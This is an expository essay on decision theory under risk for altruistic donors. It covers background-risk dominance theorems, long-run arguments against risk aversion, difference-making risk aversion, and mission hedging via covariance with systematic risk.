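Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, discovered the effect independently of Tarsney. They proved that for any two gambles with finite averages, some independent background risk makes the one with the higher average dominate. No such background can make the one with the lower average dominate, and adding more independent noise never undoes the dominance. The backgrounds they construct look almost normal. For an even chance of losing $10 or winning $12, they mix a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, weighted at 99%, with a heavier-tailed distribution weighted at 1%, which brings the overall standard deviation to $3,525.

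Pomatto and colleagues also reach a general conclusion about gambles that applies to donors' rules of thumb. Suppose a donor wants to score each grant separately and add up the scores of independent grants. If she never scores a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, and scores a certain benefit of 1 as 1, she must score every grant by its expected value. A cautious rule must therefore either give scores that can't be added across independent grants or sometimes favor a dominated option.

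Xiaosheng Mu joined these three economists to write *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, which replaces the specially constructed background with a simple test that compares two numbers.

The *exponential size* of the background, S(W), measures how gradually its density g rises from the left:

S(W) = 1 / (the largest value of g′(a)/g(a)).

For a Laplace distribution, this is the distance over which the density changes by a factor of e, about 2.72.

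The *riskiness* of the bet, R(X), is an index devised by Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano. It is the positive number R that solves

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

A person whose valuation is −e^(−w/R) is indifferent to the bet, and anyone with a more sharply curved exponential valuation refuses it. So when R is high, even mildly cautious people with exponential valuations refuse the bet.

The theorem is that accepting a bet with a positive average is dominant whenever R(X) ≤ S(W). In the proof, G(a) is the probability that W is at most a.

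1. Accepting X is dominant if W + X is no more likely than W to fall at or below any level a. Because X and W are independent, this means that E[G(a − X)] ≤ G(a) for every a.
2. One can read this inequality as a statement about an imaginary person whose valuation is G. It holds if she would refuse the *opposite* bet, −X, at every level a.
3. A person with the risk-loving valuation e^(a/S) refuses −X exactly when E[e^(−X/S)] ≤ 1, which is the condition R(X) ≤ S.
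4. By the definition of S(W), G never curves upwards as sharply as e^(a/S) does. The imaginary person is therefore more risk-averse than the risk-loving one, and refuses −X too.

If S(W) is less than s, some favorable bet with riskiness of at most s is not dominant, so the bound is exact.

An even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 has a riskiness of about $110. Accepting it is therefore dominant if the person's other wealth has a standard deviation of at least $156 under a Laplace distribution, or at least $200 under a logistic distribution (a bell shape with exponential tails). Multiplying the bet by 100 multiplies these thresholds by 100, to $15,569 and $19,967. An investor with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. On these assumptions, one day of market risk is enough to make accepting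 the $10 bet dominant.

The Basic Gamble has a riskiness of 2.08 lives, so a Laplace background with a standard deviation of three lives makes it dominant. For the donor with two grants, choosing the risky one over the safe one amounts to accepting a 90% chance of losing two lives and a 10% chance of gaining 28. That bet has a riskiness of about 32 lives, and a Laplace background with a standard deviation of 45 lives is enough to make it dominant. If the risky grant had a 7% chance of success, it would save 2.1 lives on average, against the safe grant's two. The riskiness would then rise to about 284 lives and the required standard deviation to about 400. A smaller advantage requires more background uncertainty, but even 400 lives is tiny in a world of eight billion people.

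Real people nevertheless refuse such bets. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* cites a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. Mu et al. see this as a sign of narrow framing, the habit of judging a gamble separately from everything else one owns, which explains the refusals but doesn't justify them.

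### Conditions on the background

The theorems hold only if the left tail of W is heavy enough, meaning that the probability of worse and worse totals falls no faster than exponentially. A normal distribution fails this condition because its density falls by a larger factor with each step further below the average, so S(W) is zero. A distribution with a worst possible total also fails, because a bet that might lose would make an even worse total possible. The earlier REU calculation still works for a normal W, but dominance at every level of value does not hold.

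The practical difference may be small. With a normal W, a favorable bet improves the chance of reaching every level except possibly those about σ²/R or more below the average. For the donor's choice, with a standard deviation of a million lives, those levels start some 32 billion lives below the average, or more than 30,000 standard deviations. If wealth can't fall below zero, as when bankruptcy protects a debtor, the far tail doesn't matter. The $10 bet is then dominant for a person with normally distributed wealth averaging $100,000 at a standard deviation of $3,319.

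Someone whose valuation gives enormous importance to the far tail can still object. The clearest case is the exponential valuation u(w) = −e^(−αw). The average of u(W + X) is the average of u(W) multiplied by E[e^(−αX)], so W drops out of the comparison and she refuses the same bets whatever the background. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if the tail is heavy enough for the theorem to apply to a bet she refuses, the average of u is minus infinity with or without the bet, and her valuation can't rank the two options. With thin tails, the averages are finite and she still refuses. But to refuse the donor's risky grant, she would have to think that the value of an extra life halves each time the world gains 22 lives, and Rabin's theorem fully applies to this kind of valuation.

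Tarsney argues that an altruist's uncertainty about total value should have heavy tails in any case. With thin tails, as the totals became more extreme, she would have to be ever more confident that the universe contains one particular amount of value rather than one unit more or less. She has no evidence that could distinguish such close totals. This argument is persuasive about the shape of the distribution, but how wide it should be is a separate question, which a later section discusses.

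Additivity matters because an act that multiplied W would have a larger effect when W was larger. Greater uncertainty about W would then also mean greater uncertainty about the act's effect, X, so X might never become small relative to the background uncertainty.

Independence between X and W can easily fail. Suppose the altruist doesn't know whether insects are conscious. If they are, the total value of the world is very different and a grant to protect insects is worth far more, so learning W would tell her something about X. By the first-order calculation, an REU maximizer then values the bet at an average in which r′ weights what the bet does at each level of W, rather than at its plain average. If r squares probabilities, good done in the worst worlds counts almost double and good done in the best worlds counts for almost nothing. Suppose one grant helps only if the world is in the bottom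 half of her distribution, and another does the same amount of good, with the same probability, only if it is in the top half. If the two halves are otherwise alike in how the grants work, she values the first grant three times as highly as the second, however small both are.

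## The long-run version: one choice among many

An altruist's choice is small compared with all the other choices that she and people like her will make, as well as with the world she doesn't control. One risky grant may well fail, but a hundred independent ones, each better on average than its safe alternative, will almost certainly do more good in total than the safe ones. It is harder than it seems to turn this into a sound argument for ignoring risk, though many people find the reasoning natural.

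### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One refused, because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. But Samuelson proved that if an expected utility maximizer would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he must also refuse the series.

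The proof works backwards. Whatever wealth the colleague has after 99 bets, he would refuse another, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. Likewise, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A long losing run is very unlikely, but it could cost up to $10,000, and someone who minds losing $100 this much must mind the larger losses enough to outweigh the likely gain.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking $1 to win $2. An insurance company adds to its total risk when it insures more ships, but taking on more owners divides the same risk among more people. He therefore accepted that small stakes make a person nearly risk-neutral, and denied only that repetition does.

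His theorem requires the colleague to refuse the bet at every wealth level across a range of almost $30,000, which few people with a concave utility function would do. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) showed that without that condition, expected utility maximizers can accept a long series of bets that they would refuse singly. But for some standard utility functions, repetition makes the bets less acceptable. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan 2024) considers only bets that can't bankrupt the person. With a relative risk aversion of 2, she needs wealth of about $400 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. With $10,001, she would refuse the hundred bets only if her relative risk aversion were above 8.5, and the single bet only if it were above 48.

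Repetition therefore does little to change such a person's mind. The long-run argument matters more for REU maximizers, whose caution doesn't fade as the stakes shrink.

### Zhao's two premises

Older long-run arguments relied on an infinite series of choices, which nobody faces, and Tarsney reports a general consensus that these arguments fail. Michael Zhao offers a more careful version in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2021). Suppose a deadly disease has infected 1,000 people. Response A has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody, while response B is certain to save exactly 400. Many people would choose B, and Zhao grants for the sake of argument that this is permissible.

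Over a hundred independent outbreaks, always choosing A saves 50,000 people on average and always choosing B saves 40,000. Zhao puts the chance that A does worse at 2.8%. (This counts a tie at exactly 40,000. The chance that A saves strictly fewer is 1.8%.) But a risk-averse person gives bad outcomes extra weight, so a low probability alone needn't persuade her, and she probably won't face a hundred identical outbreaks anyway. Zhao's argument therefore has two premises:

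1. Take a long series of independent choices, each between an option with a higher expected value and a safer one with a lower expected value. Everyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer always to take the higher expected value. The choices can differ from each other, as long as no single one has stakes that swamp the rest.
2. In each choice, one should do what the policy one prefers for the whole series prescribes.

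It follows that she should maximize expected value in each of these choices, including those she will face only once.

The first premise depends on the average advantage growing faster than the risk. Over n outbreaks, the average advantage of A is 100n lives, while the standard deviation of the number saved is 500√n. The advantage is twice the standard deviation after 100 outbreaks and twenty times after 10,000. Zhao uses Ross's theorem to conclude that, given enough outbreaks, a person will prefer the risky policy unless her valuation falls exponentially, or faster, as the total falls. If her valuation is exactly exponential, repetition doesn't affect her choice, so if she would refuse one bet, she would refuse any number of them.

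However, "extraordinarily risk-averse" covers more people than the phrase suggests. If someone has a relative risk aversion of 2, the value she places on the total falls without limit as the total approaches zero. She would therefore refuse any series of bets, however long and favorable, that had even a tiny chance of leaving nothing.

Zhao defends the second premise in two ways. The first appeals to resolute choice, the principle that you should pick the best plan at the outset and stick to it. Someone who prefers a hundred risky choices to a hundred safe ones, but plays safe each time, ends up with the series she wanted to avoid. The second appeals to a form of rule consequentialism, on which you should follow the rule you would most like everyone to follow. A disease agency may face only one outbreak, but if every agency plays safe, they all like the overall result less than if every agency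 had taken the risk. No agency has a reason to exempt itself that the others don't also have.

### Does the policy bind the single choice?

Stefánsson's *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (2020) rejects resolute choice. A person can intend to accept tomorrow's gamble, but she can't choose it until tomorrow. Suppose she has the preferences of Samuelson's colleague and meets the hundred bets one at a time. Each of her successive selves would rather refuse its own bet, whatever it expects the others to do. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and all hundred refuse, even though each considers the long run.

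Zhao also concedes that a person near the end of her life may have too few choices left for the first premise to apply. Resolute choice could therefore require an old official to play safe in the same outbreak in which a young one should take the risk. Zhao accepts this consequence and notes that anyone who finds it absurd could instead conclude that risk aversion was never permissible.

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Johanna Thoma (2019) uses similar premises to argue against Buchak's theory. If an REU maximizer squares probabilities and her utility function u is linear, she values one of Samuelson's bets at −$25 but accepts any series of three or more. Thoma adds the common view that a decision should take into account everything relevant to it. If the REU maximizer is resolute, that includes all the risky choices in her life, and she will then treat small gambles almost as a risk-neutral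 person would. She would be cautious about them only in imaginary cases with no other choices before or after.

A defender of REU can avoid this by giving up resolute choice, or by letting people consider as few of their choices together as they like. But then the theory offers little guidance. Suppose taking an unreliable train to work is a gamble like Samuelson's, and cycling is safe. An REU maximizer would cycle if she planned two days at a time, but take the train if she planned three. Thoma accepts the first premise for small stakes, and argues that disputing the second would save REU but make it nearly useless.

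An altruist often doesn't need the second premise, because with enough background uncertainty even her last self will accept a small favorable bet. Her own past and future gambles add to that uncertainty.

### How long the series has to be

*Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2022) argues mainly against the first premise. Wilkinson grants that risk-averse theories usually agree with expected value in the limit, and proves theorems to that effect, but points out that a result about the limit doesn't show how many choices an actual life contains. In one example, $50 can either cure one person of blindness for certain or pay for lobbying that has a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101. Someone who values the square root of the number cured prefers a policy of lobbying only if she will face the choice more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic valuation, she must face it at least 5,060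 times.

For an REU maximizer who squares probabilities, a simple formula gives the approximate number. Let μ be the average advantage of the risky option over a certain alternative, and σ its standard deviation. Over n repetitions, the risky policy's REU falls short of its expected value by about σ√(n/π). The average advantage, nμ, makes up for this when

n > σ²/(πμ²).

| Choice | Average advantage of the risky option | Standard deviation | Repetitions needed |
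|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson's bet | $50 | $150 | 3 |
| Zhao's outbreak | 100 lives | 500 lives | 8 |
| The donor's two grants | 1 life | 9 lives | 25 |
| Wilkinson's lobbying | 0.01 cures | 10 cures | about 320,000 |

A donor who made the last choice every day would need almost 900 years. Halving the average advantage quadruples the number of repetitions needed. If the two options have the same expected value, no number of repetitions is enough.

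Zhao and Wilkinson both discuss single choices with very high stakes. Zhao's first premise excludes such choices, and the example given is an ordinary person who must choose between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million. Zhao concedes that the argument creates no obligation to maximize expected value when one decision outweighs all the others combined. Rule consequentialism makes the series longer by pooling everyone's decisions, but that doesn't help if one choice still outweighs all the rest combined.

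Wilkinson gives the same exception more weight. For any finite series of other choices, some choice is large enough that even a moderately risk-averse person will still choose the safe option. The examples include Harry Truman's decision to use atomic bombs and a leader's decision to start a war. Suppose an official who squares probabilities already takes the risky option in every ordinary outbreak. She would need about 1.6 million such outbreaks in the background before she preferred an even chance of saving a million people to saving 400,000 for certain.

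Thoma holds that a theory that matches expected utility theory over small stakes is not a real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that in ethics it matters most to get the largest decisions right, and that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism because the two agree about most everyday choices. Wilkinson's argument is stronger, because the fact that a person has been nearly risk-neutral over thousands of grants is no evidence about what she should do when the stakes are thousands of times higher.

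### Bets that end the series

Repetition also helps only if wins on some bets can offset losses on others. If one coin toss settled all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the colleague would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which is the original bet at a hundred times the size. Zhao doesn't apply the argument to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because a theory that is false in one choice is false in all of them.

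A further problem arises when a loss prevents later bets. In a January 2022 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it. He asks Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried, who felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, answered that repeated play might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

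Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and the world survives n rounds with a probability of 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Expected value, as a multiple of the start | Chance that anything is left | Value if anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that anything remains is only about 1 in 840. A risk-neutral player would always prefer to play one more round, but if she never stops, she loses everything with probability 1, so no plan is best for her.

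The tosses are independent, but the payoffs are not, because a win in the tenth round is worth something only after nine earlier wins. In Zhao's outbreaks, a failure doesn't affect the next outbreak, whereas here the first failure ends the series, on average in about the second round. If the stakes were fixed and a loss didn't stop play, an REU maximizer who squares probabilities would accept a series of about 800 rounds. But when everything is at stake in each round, repetition makes a bad result almost certain, so the intuition that supports maximizing expected value in the outbreaks counts against it here.

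Compounding can have this effect even without the risk of total loss. Suppose the player stakes half of what she has each time, with the same odds. Her expected wealth grows by 1% per round and reaches 2.7 times its starting level after a hundred rounds. But the most likely result is 51 wins and 49 losses, which leaves her with about two millionths of what she started with. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticizes a decision theory textbook by Chernoff and Moses for advising readers to repeat any game with a favorable expected value, and gives a compounding game as a counterexample.

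Some social risks are more favorable because people can abandon failures and keep successes. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson imagines a reform, such as legalizing recreational drugs, that has an even chance of costing society 100 units of wellbeing per generation or gaining it 200. If the planner squares probabilities and considers only one generation, she values the reform at −25 and refuses it. If she can stop a failure after one generation but let a success run for two, its value rises to +25. For this to work, society must survive the first generation and still be able to reverse the reform.

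## Caring about one's own difference instead of the total

The arguments so far add the donor's grant to something larger, either the rest of the world or the rest of her choices. A donor who wants *her* gift to do good may see no reason to add either. She compares the world with her grant to the world without it. If W is the value of the rest of the world and X is the value of her grant, the difference is (W + X) − W = X. W cancels out however much or little she knows about it, which leaves nothing larger to compare X with.

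Two cautious donors are considering the risky grant, which has a 1-in-10 chance of preventing thirty deaths. One ranks gambles by the average of the square root of value. The other is an REU maximizer who squares probabilities and has a linear utility function. The table shows how many lives saved for certain each donor would consider as good as the grant.

| Donor | If she evaluates her own difference | If she evaluates total value |
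|---|---|---|
| Square-root valuation | 0.3 | 2.99998 |
| Squares probabilities | 0.3 | 2.99998 |

In the last column, the rest of the world is worth exactly a million lives for the square-root donor, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a million lives for the REU maximizer. The safe grant is worth two lives throughout. Both donors therefore choose the risky grant if they care about the total and the safe one if they care about their own difference. (Their figures agree in the middle column because both rules value a chance p of saving Y lives, and otherwise none, at p²Y.)

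Even mild caution of this kind can redirect a lot of money. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, considers someone who would pass up saving 10 people for certain only if she had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor would need a 1% chance, and the two donors above would need 10%. In one of the study's models, the 3% donor would give nothing to any of the projects it examined for preventing existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* (2026), on dividing a fund between causes, includes worldviews that penalize a chance of having no effect. Such a worldview would penalize helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain, but would not penalize helping one that certainly suffers half as much as a human.

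### What counts as a difference

Greaves and colleagues define pure benevolence as preferring one act to another exactly when the first is better. They first set aside people who want to be the direct cause of something good. In their example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to save the child herself. They see a similar mistake when an animal lover takes a job at a shelter although a bank job would let her pay for three shelter workers.

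Their main target is difference-making in the "outcome-comparison" sense, where the difference someone makes by an act is how much better the outcome is if she performs it than if she does nothing. By this measure, Jacinta does worse by jumping in than by leaving the rescue to Abdullah, so someone who wants to make a large difference has no reason to push ahead of a better rescuer.

A preference for making a large difference can still be odd. Suppose Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If he always prefers to make more of a difference, he must hope for the severe landslide. But he can't choose how severe it is, and he should help in either case, so this preference never makes him act badly. A donor who maximizes the *expected* difference she makes doesn't act badly either, because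 she ranks her options exactly as someone who maximizes expected total value would. Greaves and colleagues object to combining a concern for difference-making with risk aversion.

They assume for the sake of argument that it is clear what "doing nothing" means. In practice, the choice of baseline can reverse a cautious donor's decision. Suppose she squares probabilities and a standing order will send her money to the risky grant unless she cancels it. Relative to that baseline, switching to the safe grant has a 90% chance of saving two more lives and a 10% chance of saving 28 fewer. She values the switch at −28 + 0.81 × 30 = −3.7 lives, so she leaves the order in place. If the money would otherwise stay in her bank account, she picks the safe grant, even though the people who need help face the same prospects in both cases.

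### A dominated choice

In their first main argument, Greaves and colleagues consider a fair coin and a world whose value depends on how it lands. The table shows the total value under each option, where x is positive.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Anyone averse to risk in her own difference will prefer A if x is small enough. Both donors from the start of this section value B's difference at (20 + x)/4, so they prefer A whenever x is below 20. (The 2022 working paper puts the limit for the square-root donor at 2.5, which is too low, so the problem is larger than it suggests.)

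When x is 19, A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 39, so B stochastically dominates A. A donor who still picks A can't be doing so to make the world better, since A's only advantage is that her contribution is the same whichever way the coin lands. She can reply that A is not dominated in terms of the *difference* she makes, and Greaves and colleagues agree, but this reply only restates what she cares about.

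B acts as insurance in this example because it does its good when the world is otherwise worse. However, the same thing happens when the donor's act is independent of everything else. With enough background uncertainty of the right shape, the risky grant dominates the safe one, but a donor who cares about her own difference still takes the safe one.

*Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023) contains a more general result. Suppose someone is indifferent between any two investments with the same distribution of returns, however each is correlated with the other risks she bears. If she also ranks her overall prospects by their distribution alone, she must maximize expected value. For example, suppose a fair coin determines whether the rest of the world is worth 0 (heads) or 20 (tails). One grant adds 20 on heads, and another adds 20 on tails. Both grants have the same chance of adding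 20, but the first makes the total certain to be 20, while the second makes it equally likely to be 0 or 40. A donor who is indifferent between the grants, and who cares only about the chances of different totals, must be indifferent between a certain 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40. So a risk-averse donor cannot both judge grants only by the distribution of the good they do and care only about how the world is likely to turn out.

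### Collective defeat

In the second argument, Rio and Renzo each choose between two interventions. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both choose it, exactly one of them succeeds.

Rio and Renzo save four lives for certain if both choose Risky, but the net benefit is only 4 − 2x if both choose Safe. Someone averse to risk in the difference he makes himself nevertheless prefers Safe when x is small. If Rio and Renzo value outcomes by the square root of lives saved, or square the probabilities, each values Risky at one life and chooses Safe for any x below 1. When x is 0.9, they achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved, although they could have saved four.

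The loss is certain because the two gambles are perfectly opposed. If the gambles were independent, a large enough group of cautious donors would still almost certainly do worse, for the same reason that a long series of safe grants does.

Benevolent people also sometimes fail together, as when two friends who both prefer curry meet for pizza because each expects the other to go there. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of failure, in which people agree on all the probabilities, but every combination of choices from which nobody would want to deviate alone is dominated, state by state, by another combination open to them. People who maximize the expectation of the same function of total value can't fail in this way. Nobody would want to deviate alone from the combination with the highest expectation, because no deviation can raise it.

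But people who care only about the total can fail this way if they differ in how risk-averse they are. Greaves and colleagues themselves give an example, which works with the following numbers of lives saved.

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong does B | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

A coin decides between the two figures in each cell. Hong squares probabilities, and by her own standard B is better whatever Liu does. Liu is risk-neutral, and B is also better by his standard whatever Hong does. Both therefore choose B and end up with 49 or 149, when they could have had 50 or 150. Greaves and colleagues suggest either that benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, or that the definition should exclude failures to match degrees of risk aversion. Both answers are awkward for someone who thinks benevolent people may reasonably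 differ about risk, so the argument from the dominated choice is the stronger of their two.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being cautious about the difference they make *together*. But it is hard to see why the group should include only them. If it grows to include everyone, their concern barely differs from concern for the total.

Some donors object to unknown odds rather than long ones, and their choices together can also save fewer lives. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ball will be drawn from each urn. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on, with Bussaba betting on black and Rochana on red. A winning bet saves 10 people if it is on the known urn and 12 if it is on the unknown one. If both women think the chance of either color in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%,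 and judge each bet by its worst case, they value a bet on the known urn at 5 lives and a bet on the unknown one at 4.8. Both therefore choose the known urn and save 10 people between them. If both had chosen the unknown urn, one of them would have been certain to win, and they would have saved 12.

### Buchak on dividing donations

Many donors split their money between charities. Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor who thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting the gift may reduce the donor's chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Greaves and colleagues think this kind of splitting typically results from difference-making risk aversion. Buchak defends splitting in some cases for donors who care only about doing the most good.

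In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 adds 2 units of value if the charity's method works well and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose each method independently has an even chance of working well, and the donor weights each possible improvement over the worst result by the square of its probability. Giving everything to one charity is then worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5 units to her. Splitting the money is worth 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625, because it raises the chance of getting at least 3 units from 50% to 75%. If the charities rely on opposing theories of a disease, so that exactly one of them will work well, splitting guarantees 3 units. She would therefore split even if one charity were slightly worse on average.

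These figures assume that the status quo is "flat", meaning that the donor is certain of the value of everything else. Buchak acknowledges that splitting may lose its appeal when the status quo isn't flat, and cites Tarsney's theorem as one reason. If the value of the rest of the world is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 units, the advantage of splitting falls from 0.125 units to about 0.00014. Almost any difference in the charities' averages then justifies giving everything to the better one. Buchak also points out that if other donors favor one charity by at least $200, a risk-avoidant donor should give all of her money to the other, as a hedge on everyone's behalf. A donor who cares about her own difference ignores the rest of the world's value and other donors' gifts, because doing nothing always makes a difference of zero, so her status quo is flat by definition.

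Buchak suggests that we could also keep diversification by treating giving as something donors do collectively. Their combined donations may be large enough to outweigh the background uncertainty, in which case the second premise of the smallness argument fails. This is a good reason for the whole pool of donations to be diverse, but it doesn't follow that each donor should divide her own $200, since she may do more for the pool by giving it all to whatever the others have neglected. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues instead that we should not be risk-averse at all when choosing between gambles with other people's welfare.

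A donor who is cautious about the total doesn't generally prefer to be sure of making a difference, either. Buchak compares three programs in a world that may turn out very badly (−100), neutrally (0) or very well (100). Each adds one unit of value on average. A steady program slightly improves the neutral outcome, insurance makes the very bad outcome one percentage point less likely, and a lottery ticket makes the very good outcome one percentage point more likely. The table shows what each program is worth to a donor who squares probabilities, if the very bad and very good outcomes each start with a 10% probability.

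| Program | Value of her own difference | Increase in the value of the world's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Insurance | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| Lottery ticket | 0.01 | 0.21 |

A donor who is cautious about the total chooses insurance, even though it is 99% likely to change nothing. Buchak finds that when the three programs are equally good on average, neither risk aversion nor risk seeking gives a donor a reason to rank the steady program first. Aversion to unknown probabilities can give her one. But if she prefers the steady program because it is sure to achieve something, she must care about her own difference.

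### The wish for a meaningful life

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with this preference want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant with her life. If she instead spends the money trying to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen, her sacrifice may seem to have been for nothing, however well the world turns out. On this view, it makes sense to be cautious about the difference one makes, because a futile gift adds no meaning to the giver's life.

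Greaves and colleagues reply that this is barely coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence. Once a donor accepts that the safe choice gives the world worse prospects, she can't easily think that making it is a more meaningful way to be benevolent. They call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". The reply is convincing against donors who began giving to help other people, as most would say they did. It is much less convincing against someone who openly wants an achievement of her own, as a surgeon might want to operate on patients herself rather than raise money for other surgeons. Greaves and colleagues claim that such a wish isn't benevolence, but they don't claim that it is immoral.

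The smallness argument therefore applies only to people who care about the total. A donor who evaluates X alone can still choose the safe grant, however uncertain the rest of the world is and however tiny her gift is beside it. She has a reason to change only if it troubles her that she would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 for the world over an even chance of 10 or 39. If it doesn't, she has made no mistake about probability, but she can't say she chose the safe grant for the sake of the people it helps.

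## Small bets that rise and fall with everyone else's

A donor who cares about the total may still have reason to be cautious about a small bet. The case for near-neutrality relies on its third premise, that X, the value of her act, is independent of W, the value of everything else. Investments are the clearest exception, because a stock market that makes her richer also makes other donors richer.

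### The covariance formula

If X is small, u(W + X) is close to u(W) + u′(W)X, whatever W turns out to be. The act therefore raises the average of u by about E[u′(W)X]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

gain ≈ E[u′(W)] × E[X] + Cov(u′(W), X).

The covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. u′(W) is the value of one more unit, which is greatest when the world is doing badly. If X is independent of W, only the first term remains, and the altruist should rank small acts by their expected value. If X tends to be high when W is high, the second term is negative and counts against the act.

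Making the bet smaller doesn't reduce its covariance relative to its expected gain. A bet a tenth as large has a tenth of each, while its Arrow–Pratt premium falls to a hundredth.

Most bets carry two kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risk affects only one bet, such as the chance that a company's founders quarrel. It has no covariance with W, so a small bettor can ignore it. Systematic risk, such as the chance of a recession, affects many bets at once and matters to her however little she stakes.

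Suppose the other donors to a cause will have $150 million in a boom and $50 million in a bust, each equally likely, and that the good their money does grows with the logarithm of the total. (W is now an amount of money, so even someone who is risk-neutral about lives can have this u.) A new donor can make a bet that wins $1.2 million in the boom and loses $1 million in the bust. The bet gains $100,000 on average, but an extra dollar does three times as much good in the bust as in the boom. The win adds about 1.2/150 = 0.008 to the good done and the loss subtracts about 1/50 = 0.02, so she should refuse. If a coin flip unrelated to the economy decides the same bet, she may win or lose in either a boom or a bust, and she should accept. The table shows the certain sum that would be as good as each bet.

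| Bet, at even odds | Wins in the boom, loses in the bust | Independent coin |
|---|---|---|
| Win $120,000 or lose $100,000 | −$45,000 | +$9,900 |
| Win $1.2 million or lose $1 million | −$457,000 | +$90,000 |
| Win $12 million or lose $10 million | −$5.2 million | −$1,200 |

In the last row she should narrowly refuse even the independent coin, because a loss of $10 million is no longer small beside $50 million. A slightly smaller stake would make the coin worth taking. But she should refuse the bet on the boom at any stake, unless it offers more than $3 for each dollar at risk. She should also accept the reverse bet, which wins a dollar in the bust, if it loses less than $3 in the boom, even though it may lose money on average. Choosing investments that pay off when money is most useful is called mission hedging, which the next section discusses.

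The REU maximizer who squares probabilities also requires three-to-one odds to take a small bet that wins if W falls in the better half of her distribution and loses if it falls in the worse half. This is true however uncertain she is about W.

### Christiano's objection and the thousand managers

In a 2013 essay, Christiano rejects the smallness argument, which he would once have made by comparing one investor's money with that of all the world's philanthropists. People give away a fairly steady share of their income, so if the average investor does 10% better, a typical charity will have about 10% more money, however many donors it has.

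Christiano uses a standard financial argument to explain why a donor's own portfolio would tend to follow the market. If two investors hold equally profitable portfolios that don't move together perfectly, each can reduce her risk by swapping half of hers for half of the other's. Once everyone has made all such trades, they hold much the same mixture and lose money at the same times. Christiano acknowledges that real markets fall short of this, but to a first approximation a donor will be poor when other donors are poor. Her attitude to risk should therefore depend on how quickly returns diminish for the cause as a whole, not on the size of her own contribution.

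The essay reaches a similar result for people who invest for the very long run and want the largest expected share of the world's wealth. In the example above, the $1.2 million she wins in the boom equals 0.8% of the other donors' total, while the $1 million she loses in the bust equals 2%, so her expected share falls even though her expected wealth rises. For a small investor, maximizing expected share is the same as applying the covariance formula with a logarithmic u.

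Christiano still recommends risky investments, but for different reasons. Shares have historically returned so much more than safe assets that even someone with a logarithmic u should hold a lot of them, and the returns to most causes probably diminish more slowly than a logarithmic u implies. Christiano also suspects that other altruists invest too cautiously. If so, a small donor can offset their caution by holding only shares.

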